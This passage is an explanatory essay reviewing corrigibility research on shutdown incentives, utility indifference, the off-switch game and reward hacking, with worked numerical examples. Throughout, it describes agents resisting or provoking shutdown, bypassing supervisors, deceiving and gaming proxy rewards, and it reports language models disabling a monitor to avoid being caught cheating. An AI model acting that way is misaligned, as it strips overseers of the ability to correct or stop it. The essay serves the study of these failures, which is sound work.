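- 0.1 × 99 + 0.9c if it makes a press more likely

The agent will resist shutdown if c is below 97.75 and seek it if c is above 100.25. Soares and colleagues prove in their Theorems 1 and 2 that, in general, a low enough payoff makes it worthwhile to prevent the button press and a high enough one makes it worthwhile to cause it. Seeking shutdown may be more dangerous than resisting it, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm so that people will press it.

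A payoff of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but the agent also behaves well anywhere between 97.75 and 100.25. The width of this safe range depends on how much the agent must give up to manipulate. If it gives up only 0.01, the range shrinks to between 99.9775 and 100.0025. Soares and colleagues also note in a footnote that the payoff has to be closer to the balanced value as this amount gets smaller. Exact balance is therefore necessary only in the limit where the agent gives up nothing. More capable agents will probably give up less to manipulate, so designers would have less room for error with them.

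Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated a similar problem. An agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After the press, it loses 2 for each petrol car, so it switches to electric cars, which earn 1. The agent can make one fewer car per time step to lobby for an earlier or later press, and it lobbies for a later one. Holtman then varied the post-press reward for each electric car in steps of 0.5. The agent delayed the press at rewards of 1.5 and below, hastened it at 2.5 and above, and stopped lobbying only at 2.

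### A correction that keeps the balance

A fixed payoff stops working when the agent's prospects change. An agent that wins a lottery, for instance, suddenly has more to lose from shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a technique from Stuart Armstrong called *utility indifference*, which adds a correction f(a) to the shutdown payoff. The correction depends on the agent's first action, a, and has to make the two cases equally good:

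E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)

Solving for the correction gives:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first action fixes f(a), so if somebody then presses the button, the agent chooses its second action to maximize U_S and shuts down (Theorem 3). Each first action a has expected utility E[U_N | no press, a], however likely a press is. When choosing its first action, the agent therefore won't sacrifice any utility to change that likelihood (Theorem 4), and it acts as though it were certain that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

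Soares and colleagues don't ask what happens if the correction is slightly wrong, but this is easy to test. False beliefs do no harm by themselves, since the agent uses the same beliefs to calculate the correction and to choose an action. If it wrongly thinks that normal operation is worth 150, the correction rises to match. Problems arise when the two calculations differ, perhaps because a separately trained part of the system supplies the correction. If the correction is too high by e for every action, each action is worth an extra e times the probability that the button is pressed. In the example, the agent gains from manipulation when 0.4 times the size of the error exceeds the utility it loses by manipulating. If it loses 1, the error must be more than 2.5 in either direction. If it loses 0.01, an error of more than 0.025 is enough.

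Small errors weaken Theorem 4, because the agent will accept a small loss, in proportion to the error, to influence the button. Errors that differ between actions are worse. The agent will favor actions whose correction is overestimated, and the more options it searches, the larger the overestimate it is likely to find. Filbry and colleagues found that language models often give incoherent probabilities in separate conversations, which suggests that such mismatches would be common.

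The timing of the compensation matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent whatever reward it would expect once it has reached the button. The agent could still have a reason to take a route that avoids the button.

### Failures that exact balance doesn't prevent

Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machinery, and making the machines stop when somebody presses the button would take slightly more work. By Theorem 6, the agent won't do the extra work, however small it is and however bad unstoppable machinery would be by the standards of U_S. This is because of the minus sign in the correction. If unstoppable machines make shutdown worse by 1,000, the correction goes up by 1,000, and the agent loses nothing. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, describes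 the same objection to Armstrong's original proposal and includes the warning "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

Theorem 6 is itself sensitive to error. Suppose the agent applies only 90% of the correction and a press has a probability of 0.5. An action is then worth 0.95 times its normal value plus 0.05 times its shutdown value, so the agent cares a little about shutdown going well. If unstoppable machinery would make shutdown worse by 100, the agent will sacrifice up to about 5 to avoid it. But if shutdown is worth 0 before the correction and normal operation is worth 100, the agent will also sacrifice up to about 4 to make a press less likely. Holtman found the same trade-off in the car factory, where an agent with the correction at 90% strength stopped building an assembly line that it couldn't turn off but began to lobby again.

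In the second failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can just watch, or it can first build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Theorem 5 implies that the agent evaluates both plans as if the button will not be pressed. If it just watches, this assumption gives it no information about the coin, so the plan is worth 5. If it builds the arm, an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, so the plan is worth 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

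More accurate balancing can't fix this. Neither would a modest penalty, since the agent would still build the arm if doing so reduced the payoff by 4. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent without access to its button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it is unlucky, so that people will shut it down.

### Indifference conflicts with sensible betting

The coin problem is a case of a more general conflict, which a short proof on an alignment forum establishes. The conflict involves two conditions. The first requires the agent to take the action with more expected utility when two actions make a button press equally likely. The second requires the agent to take one action over another if it is better both when somebody presses the button and when nobody does, even if the two actions make a press more or less likely. The second condition prevents the agent from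 accepting a worse outcome in both cases just to influence the button.

No agent with consistent preferences can always meet both. Suppose a robot can bet on whether somebody will press its button, and a winning bet pays 1. It can place the bet with a strict manager, who makes a press 90% likely, or with a lenient one, who makes it 10% likely. Each manager charges 0.1 for a bet on the more likely outcome.

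| Manager | Bet | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Press | 0.8 |
| Strict | No press | 0.1 |
| Lenient | No press | 0.8 |
| Lenient | Press | 0.1 |

The first condition implies that the robot prefers the first row to the second and the third to the fourth. The second condition implies that it prefers the second row to the third, because the bet is the same and there is no fee. It prefers the fourth row to the first for the same reason, so its preferences are circular.

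Small changes to the numbers don't break the circle, which remains for any fee below 0.8. Relaxing the second condition so that the robot may pay a little to influence its button doesn't help much either. If the robot ignores differences of less than 0.5, a fee of 0.6 still produces the circle. The impossibility result therefore holds under approximate indifference, unless the robot may pay nearly as much as it stands to win.

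The corrected agent of Soares and colleagues avoids the circle by accepting bets at any odds that the button will stay unpressed. If the button is pressed, people have to bear the losses, so those losses matter even though the agent is no longer supposed to be pursuing its normal goal by then.

### Changing what the agent takes into account

Soares and colleagues thought that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization, and Thornley's later proposal drops complete preferences. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) keeps utility maximization but makes the agent unsure of its utility function. Other repairs stay closer to indifference. According to Soares and colleagues, one of these, a version of Armstrong's, avoids the failure in Theorem 6, but the agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

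Holtman's agent calculates its own correction when the shutdown button is pressed. In the simulated factory, it never lobbied at any level of lobbying power Holtman tested. Holtman attributes Theorem 6 partly to the choice to model the agent's utility function as something outside the world that nothing can alter. In Holtman's model, the function is part of the world. The correction subtracts what an agent with an *intact* shutdown goal would achieve, so an agent that damages its shutdown goal does worse after a press and isn't compensated for the loss. Holtman proves that this gives the agent an incentive to protect that goal.

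The agent still had no reason to protect equipment it would need only after the shutdown button was pressed, so Holtman added a large penalty that applies whenever the value achievable after shutdown falls below a threshold. The agent then gave up one car to save its electric production line. A threshold tolerates error better than a balance, because a small mistake matters only near the threshold. But the penalty covers only what the shutdown goal measures. That goal counted finished cars, so the agent still had no incentive to make a sub-agent stoppable if the sub-agent built only engines.

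Holtman's design still has an exact balance point: the agent is indifferent to tampering with the button, whether by pressing or disabling it, only if this leaves car production unchanged. If tampering would reduce production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone, and if it would raise production by 1%, the agent presses or disables the button. Engineers don't have to hit the balance point exactly, because the design is safe as long as tampering reduces production.

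Holtman's proof also assumes that nothing in the world reacts to the agent's goal. Without that assumption, the agent gains by building a device that would wreck electric car production if it detected a pure shutdown goal. The device never goes off, because the agent's actual goal always includes the correction, but building it lowers the amount that the correction subtracts. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and gives a more complex design that doesn't need the assumption.

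Ignoring the button also leads these agents to waste effort. In one simulation, just before the button was pressed, the agent stopped production to build a better petrol line that it never used.

Jessica Taylor's proposal, *causal indifference*, avoids the coin problem. The agent imagines that someone sets the button from outside, once to "pressed" and once to "not pressed", and adds up how well a plan does in the two cases. The arm doesn't control the button in these imagined cases, so the coin is still equally likely to land heads or tails, and the arm is useless to the agent.

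This method doesn't require a balanced payoff, because adding 10 to the shutdown payoff adds 10 to every plan's score and changes no choices. The agent also has a reason to keep its successors stoppable, since performance after a press always counts. But the method does need a good causal model, and small errors in that model bring back small incentives to influence whether the button is pressed. If 1% of the score comes from ordinary expected utility, with normal operation worth 100 and shutdown worth nothing, the agent will give up about 0.4 points of score to lower the probability of a press by 0.4. Arbital raises a different concern, that the agent may misjudge the real world because it ignores what a press is evidence of. People might press the button because there is a fire, and an agent that imagines a press without a cause won't allow for the fire.

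Even an agent with no interest in the shutdown button may leave people too badly informed to use it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent will do no harm on average if it obeys shutdown requests, keeps the human *vigilant* (the human asks for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse), and is *cautious* (shutting it down never leaves people worse off on average). Their results for both kinds of indifference assume that an indifferent agent will keep the human vigilant. The result for ordinary indifference also requires that the agent can still obey whatever it did first, while the result for causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exists.

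Carey and Everitt's theorem requires vigilance with probability one, which they acknowledge is strict. Relaxing this requirement gives a bound that they don't state. If vigilance lapses with probability q, and carrying on is worse than shutdown by at most L, the expected harm is at most qL. The guarantee weakens gradually when losses are limited, but even a 0.1% chance of a lapse could mean large expected harm if the loss could be catastrophic. They also propose an algorithm that imposes the three conditions directly. To use it, designers would have to know what the human values, and Carey and Everitt admit that instructions would then be much less useful.

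Some learning algorithms are indifferent to interruption without any correction. Arbital summarizes a result by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong about two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Q-learning values a situation by the best next step available from it, so an interruption doesn't make the situation look worse. Sarsa learns from what happened next, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it, though a small change to the algorithm fixes this. The result doesn't depend on balanced payoffs or a fully trained agent, but it covers only agents that can't modify themselves.

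### Replacing the balance with a margin

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the balance with a ranking. The agent receives five separate scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The total is a weighted sum, with gaps between the weights large enough that task performance can't outweigh the safety scores. If the task score lies between −1 and 1, for instance, weights of 34, 25, 17, 12 and 1 easily satisfy the conditions. These conditions are inequalities, so they still hold if a weight is slightly wrong.

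Nayebi also does the robustness test explicitly, for an agent that acts once. The agent may have learned the scores imperfectly and may plan imperfectly. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact is then at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

where C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. With the weights above, and a smallest possible impact penalty of 1, C is 0.2. If both errors are 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 1%, and if both are 0.1, it is at most 10%.

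The model error in this formula is the largest error in any possible situation, whereas training usually controls the average error. A truthfulness score could be right in almost every situation but badly wrong about one unusual kind of deception. Soares and colleagues had already objected that penalizing deception gives an agent a reason to search for deception that the penalty doesn't cover.

The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that acts repeatedly. The benefit of behaving safely now has to outweigh everything that could change later, so the agent must care very little about the future. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist when the discount factor is below 1/3 or a lower limit, and suggests capping rewards for more patient agents. But the required order of the weights makes the limit stricter than that. If γ is the discount factor, the fourth weight has to be greater than 2γ/(1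 − γ) times the sum of all the weights (with the fifth scaled by the size of the task score). That sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. (The warehouse robot's was 0.9.)

The bound on failure then grows more than ninefold with each extra round, and over ten rounds it multiplies the errors by more than 400 million. The agent might do far better than this, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. Nayebi's multi-round guarantee that people benefit overall is even more fragile. The formula works only if the task is worth its maximum in every safe situation, and even then it allows no error at all, whereas the single-round result tolerates small errors.

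Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, also relies on margins. The agent can refuse any change to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Its reward for an action is the value that the action would have under the original goal *if it refused*, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts. It receives this reward immediately and doesn't care about later rewards. Suppose that going straight to its destination is worth 100, that a detour to disable the button is worth 99, and that the bonus is 5:

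| | Refuse | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 100 | 105 |
| Disable the button first | 99 | 104 |

The best choice is to go straight and accept shutdown. Errors in the predicted values can't make the agent refuse shutdown, because each row uses the same prediction for both columns. They can still make it disable the button if it overestimates the value of the detour, relative to going straight, by more than 1. This margin is again what the agent loses by interfering. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage blocking updates when the agent loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to make sure it always loses something.

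Hudson's method also requires the agent to care only about its immediate reward, and the proof that performance doesn't suffer assumes that outcomes don't depend on which goal the agent has. An extension to successors penalizes actions that create agents without the same property, but someone must first identify those actions.

The experiments suggest that agents don't have to be optimal for the indifference method to work. In a small grid world, Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times and sent shutdown signals with 90% probability. The transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one layout and 92% in another. No other type did so in more than 10% of runs. Agents that couldn't refuse shutdown often learned to disable the signal instead.

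Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1%, though they still tried to cheat about as often. Because Hudson described the goal in a prompt rather than training the models on it, the result is mainly evidence that they can follow such a rule. No one has tested whether training would reliably produce a language model agent that cares only about its immediate reward.

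## Will an agent unsure of human preferences accept shutdown if its beliefs are wrong?

Utility indifference is meant to remove an agent's reason to resist shutdown, whereas *The Off-Switch Game* proposes giving the agent a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a robot tries to maximize a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. If the person reaches for the switch, the robot can take this as evidence that it was about to do something bad.

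### Why uncertainty favors deferring

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

- act without asking, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, by proposing the action and letting the human either allow it (worth U) or switch the robot off (worth 0)

A human who judges correctly allows the action only when U isn't negative, so deferring is worth max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so the same is true on average:

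E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. It helps because free, accurate information can't make a good decision-maker worse off on average, which is also why the warning lamp helped the warehouse robot.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives a numerical case adapted from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. So there is a 90% chance she would like the hotel, in which case it is worth 45 on average, and a 10% chance she wouldn't, in which case it is worth −5 on average. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if Alice always answers correctly, so the assistant asks.

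### How accurate does the human have to be?

Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth

0.9 × 45 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 5 × e = 40.5 − 41e

which is less than 40 once e is above about 1.2%. Neth points out that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, because we can always make the assistant more confident. A less confident assistant tolerates more error. If it thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60, booking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18 − 26e, so it keeps asking until Alice is wrong 31% of the time.

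Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of errors. They model an unreliable human as a rational player whose preferences are sometimes, at random, the exact opposite of the real ones. Their result can be rearranged into a simple test. Let G be the probability that the action is good times its average value if it is (40.5 for the hotel), and let L be the same product for the loss if it is bad (0.5). Deferring beats acting when

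L × P(human stops a bad action) > G × P(human blocks a good action)

The conclusion therefore still holds if the inequality replaces the assumption of perfect judgment. But the two kinds of error have very different effects. If Alice never turns down a hotel she would like, the assistant will ask her even if she catches only one bad hotel in ten. If she catches every bad hotel but also turns down 5% of the good ones, it won't ask, because the gain from avoiding bad hotels (0.5) is less than the loss from rejecting good ones (2.0). So an agent could defer to a supervisor who approves almost everything and bypass a more careful one.

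People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that it defers exactly when

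|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With β at 10 and σ at 20, the robot defers if μ is between −20 and 20. If σ falls to 10, it defers only if μ is between −5 and 5. A robot that learns about its user may therefore stop deferring as it becomes more certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) gets a similar result when the robot has to estimate utilities from the human's signals. If the human is fallible and the robot has no uncertainty, deferring is never optimal.

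Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. Designers could keep a robot artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that this made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Costly questions and other sources

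The original game has no penalty for asking. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption. Even a perfect answer from Alice is worth only 0.5 to the confident assistant, so if the delay carries a penalty of 1, the assistant will book without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their model, where the off switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide. Suppose that Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, but predictions of her preferences from her past bookings are wrong only 1% of the time. Relying on the records is worth 40.09 and deferring to Alice is worth 39.68, so the robot no longer does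 better by deferring.

### When the prior excludes the truth

Now suppose the assistant is certain that the hotel is worth between 10 and 90 to Alice, when the true value is −30. It is still very unsure of the value, but it gives no probability to her disliking the hotel, so L is zero. If it believes Alice never makes mistakes, it is indifferent between asking and booking. If it thinks she might wrongly say no, it books. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because the assistant will explain any refusal as a mistake. To have a reason to defer, the assistant must be unsure *whether* the action is good, not just how good it is.

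Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a programming error can have the same effect in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ describes the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a sign error that makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 whatever θ is, so the faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the human recommends. In 5% of games the human loses 50 as a result, an average loss of 2.5 across all games, and the human can never gain more than 2 in a game. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it.

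The conclusion reverses in the case where people most need the off switch. Hard-coding the robot to obey shutdown instructions makes the game worth 0.9 to the human, if the robot can't avoid places where it could receive them. Carey suggests a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that it still works when the rest of the system is wrong. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module, which brings back the problem utility indifference was meant to solve.

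More experience doesn't necessarily correct a bad prior. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, study agents whose *world model*, the set of ways they can represent how the world works, may exclude the truth. Such an agent settles on whichever available belief best fits the data it sees. Suppose undetected deception is worth 10 to an agent, honesty 6 and detected deception −10. Deception has the higher expected value only if the risk of detection is below 20%, and the true risk is 40%. If the agent can't represent any risk above 10%, it will settle on 10% and go on deceiving however often people catch it.

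The agent's own behavior can also hide the evidence it needs. In another of their models, an agent assumes that the approval rates for flattering and honest answers must add up to 100%. Suppose the true rates are 70% for flattery and 80% for honesty. An agent that always flatters sees 70% approval, infers that honesty would get 30%, and never finds out it is wrong.

Xu and colleagues report that experiments on six families of language models fit their predictions. They studied flattery, hallucination and deception, so applying the theory to shutdown is an extrapolation. However, the mathematics doesn't depend on what the actions are. An agent that can't represent how often its unapproved actions do harm could keep bypassing people despite repeated accidents. If it never asks for approval, it also won't learn how good people's judgment is.

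### Agents that might update badly

The theorem that free information is worth having assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is *certain* that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that real agents will meet either condition. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated agent should realize that it might update incorrectly.

Suppose that Alice always answers correctly, but the assistant makes the final decision and misinterprets her answer with probability d. Listening is then worth 40.5 − 41d, so the assistant does better not to listen if d is above 1.2%. Neth shows that any chance of updating wrongly makes it rational to refuse free information in at least one situation. This weakens the conclusion about deference, but an agent with slight doubts about its own updating may still defer in most cases. Agents that give extra weight to the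 worst outcomes, or that don't have precise probabilities, can also have reason to avoid information.

Neth also separates deferring to a person, which means being bound by her answer, from learning from her answer, which leaves the assistant free to act against it. If Alice is wrong 2% of the time and says no, there is still a 16% chance that she would like the hotel, and booking it is worth about 2.8 on average. An assistant that is free to choose would therefore book it despite her refusal.

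Neth grants that an agent with a sensible prior can reasonably refuse to defer to somebody who is probably mistaken. But the off-switch game was supposed to help because designers can't write down human preferences correctly, and writing down a good prior may be just as hard. I. J. Good's theorem on the value of information doesn't solve this problem, since it takes the agent's prior as given. Neth borrows another example from Russell, in which a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. With a bad enough prior, the robot would go ahead without asking.

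### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption but keep the human rational and both players' payoffs identical. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting files but doesn't know which version of the operating system the human's computer runs. The human knows the version but not which type of code the assistant has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

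| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which is worth 1.75. The inequality above explains why. With legacy code, a human who refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0 blocks the only good case and allows the only bad one.

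The conclusion that the robot should always defer therefore reverses under private information, although here bypassing the human is in the human's interest. It holds again if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, or if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. Partial improvements in information or communication do not reliably make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues show one case where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less. In another, giving the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

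### Several agents

Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems both detect a threat to undersea cables. Each system would wait for approval if the other were switched off. If both are running, each one's payoffs are:

| | Other system acts | Other system waits |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 |

Two systems that would each defer if alone can fail to defer when both are present. They do best if both wait, but each will act if it thinks the other has more than a two-thirds chance of acting.

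Deference can fail even when the agents and the human share the same payoffs. Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over from one agent to several if the value of their joint actions is the sum of the separate values. They call this result "knife-edge rather than robust" because small departures from additivity can break it. For instance, when σ and β are both 1, an agent defers if its mean estimate is at most 0.5. If acting alongside another agent adds 0.15, an agent with an estimate of 0.4 stops deferring, but one with an estimate of 0.2 still defers. The guarantee that every agent defers is therefore fragile, although any agent that strictly prefers to wait can tolerate some departure from additivity.

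Better human judgment doesn't always help either. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) reports cases where an agent seeks supervision more often as the human becomes less rational. This happened when the agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted.

### The theorem that remains

These results support a robust theorem in Weisberg's sense, although none of the papers states it in this form. Other things equal, an agent that maximizes its estimate of a person's utility will defer if it believes the harm the person would prevent exceeds the value of the good actions they would block plus any loss from asking. "Other things equal" means that the agent has no better source of the same information, that no other agent makes it worse to wait, and that deferring is better than switching off. The theorem predicts when an agent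 will defer, but it doesn't show that people will be safe, because the agent may be wrong about all of these quantities.

Developers could check some of the conditions in a real system. They can give supervisors cases with known outcomes and measure how often they block good actions and approve bad ones. They can time approvals, and compare what an agent tells its supervisor with logs of what it saw. They can also test whether the agent's confidence about ordinary requests matches how people respond.

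It is much harder to check an agent's confidence about rare, irreversible actions, where there is little data, or to find out what its prior excludes. Developers can give the agent strong evidence that a plan is harmful and see whether it changes course, but only for plans they think of testing. The assumption that the agent is trying to maximize a person's utility may be the hardest to check. *The Veto Variable* points out that training could also produce deference by rewarding it directly. So a language model may accept shutdown in tests for a reason unrelated to the off-switch game, and this wouldn't show that the theorem applies to it.

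## Do theorems about reward hacking survive limited policies and regularization?

The robot in the off-switch game tries to learn what a person wants. Most trained agents instead get a fixed *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what people care about, the *true reward*. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It implies that training on a proxy reward will raise the true reward at first and lower it later.

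*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a case from a traffic simulator. A few self-driving cars received a reward for the average speed of all traffic, which normally goes with short commutes. The cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Getting a high proxy reward at the expense of the true one is called *reward hacking*.

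### Which policies can the agent choose?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if some switch from one policy to another raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward. They prove that if the agent can use any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. But for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, they prove that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't give them all the same value.

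The warehouse robot shows why the set of policies matters. Suppose it can deliver a parcel carefully, deliver it roughly or not deliver it, with true rewards of 10, 6 and 0. The proxy reward is 10 for careful delivery and 0 otherwise. If the robot has to pick one option outright, this proxy is safe, because only a switch to careful delivery raises it. If the robot can randomize, the proxy is no longer safe. Delivering carefully 10% of the time, and otherwise not at all, has an expected reward of 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Switching to this policy from rough delivery raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 6 to 1.

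The designers could try to fix this by paying something for rough delivery. How precisely they have to set the amount depends on how finely the robot can adjust its probabilities:

| Probabilities the robot can use | Safe proxy rewards for rough delivery |
|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 0 to 10 |
| Steps of 10% | about 5.71 to 6.25 |
| Steps of 1% | about 5.98 to 6.02 |
| Any | exactly 6 |

If policies can randomize without restriction, even a tiny error in a safe proxy can make it unsafe. The theorem about finite sets of policies offers limited reassurance, because it shows only that a safe proxy exists, not that the designers have found it. A large set can still leave them almost no room for error.

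Skalse and colleagues also considered only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy and, separately, only policies that are nearly deterministic. The impossibility holds in both cases. Language models sample their words, so the stochastic version of the theorem is the relevant one. A training run passes through only finitely many policies, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

The impossibility result also depends on counting every loss, however small. If the proxy gives 5.9 for rough delivery, the pair is hackable, but no change of policy that raises the proxy reward can reduce the true reward by as much as 0.1. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest that future work ignore small losses. The theorem weakens under that looser standard because many imperfect proxies become acceptable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward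 Hacking* (2025) instead narrows the set of policies, proving that its learned reward is unhackable relative to just two, the best policy for that reward and a reference policy. This comparison is useful before deployment, though it doesn't cover any other policy that training might produce.

### What if the proxy leaves something out?

Designers often simplify a reward by omitting things. Skalse and colleagues consider a robot that can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic isn't, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

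In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) reach a much stronger conclusion, that under certain conditions, leaving anything people value out of the robot's proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily bad results. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, which compete because of a resource constraint.

Their example is a website that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, none can fall below zero, and the proxy covers only the first two. Utility starts at 16. As the system moves resources into revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20, with every attribute at 5. But the proxy is highest when the first two are at about 7.07 and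 the others are at zero, which gives a utility of 14.1.

The theorem needs more than a limit on resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first condition is, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs can ensure this. If two attributes trade off one for one and people value them equally, a robot can move resources between them forever without changing the total value. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. In the website example, the floor at zero stops the loss at 14.1, so the harm to users is not arbitrarily large.

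Two changes to the model restore the gains. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitable proxy matches true utility in every state the robot can reach. The other change is to let people update the proxy as the world changes. Updates don't help if the robot might waste resources, because the best worst-case plan is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly, people can keep redirecting it to the attributes that matter most at the time, and each step increases true utility. The robot must also let people make the updates, which is the problem that indifference and the off-switch game were meant to solve.

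A proxy that includes every attribute people value can still be dangerous if it trades them off at different rates than people do. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such proxies in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their example, a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They prove that, if the possible outcomes are bounded, some such proxy leads to an outcome as bad as a given level exactly when an *efficient* outcome is that bad. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can increase without another decreasing. The shape of the trade-offs therefore determines how much harm is possible.

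### Why the true reward rises before it falls

A proof that a proxy is hackable doesn't show how often training will lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues mention experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. For *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues generated thousands of small environments and made proxies by blending the true reward with another random one. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimized the proxy harder.

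They explain the pattern geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction improves both. But once training reaches a side of the shape, it has to move along that side, which may reduce the true reward.

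Suppose the warehouse robot's proxy mostly rewards speed, giving 9 for careful delivery, 10 for rough delivery and 0 for none. The true rewards are still 10, 6 and 0. A robot that picks among the three at random gets a true reward of 5.3. Training that follows the steepest increase in the proxy makes both kinds of delivery more common until the robot always delivers, with 47% of deliveries careful and 53% rough. The true reward is then 7.9. The only remaining way to raise the proxy is to replace careful deliveries with rough ones, which lowers the true reward to 6 once every delivery is rough.

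Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when the proxy gains too little for each unit of change in behavior. The threshold depends on an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the robot example, the angle is about 29 degrees, and a designer who knows this stops at 7.9. A designer who thinks the angle is at most 5 degrees sets the threshold too low and continues to 6.

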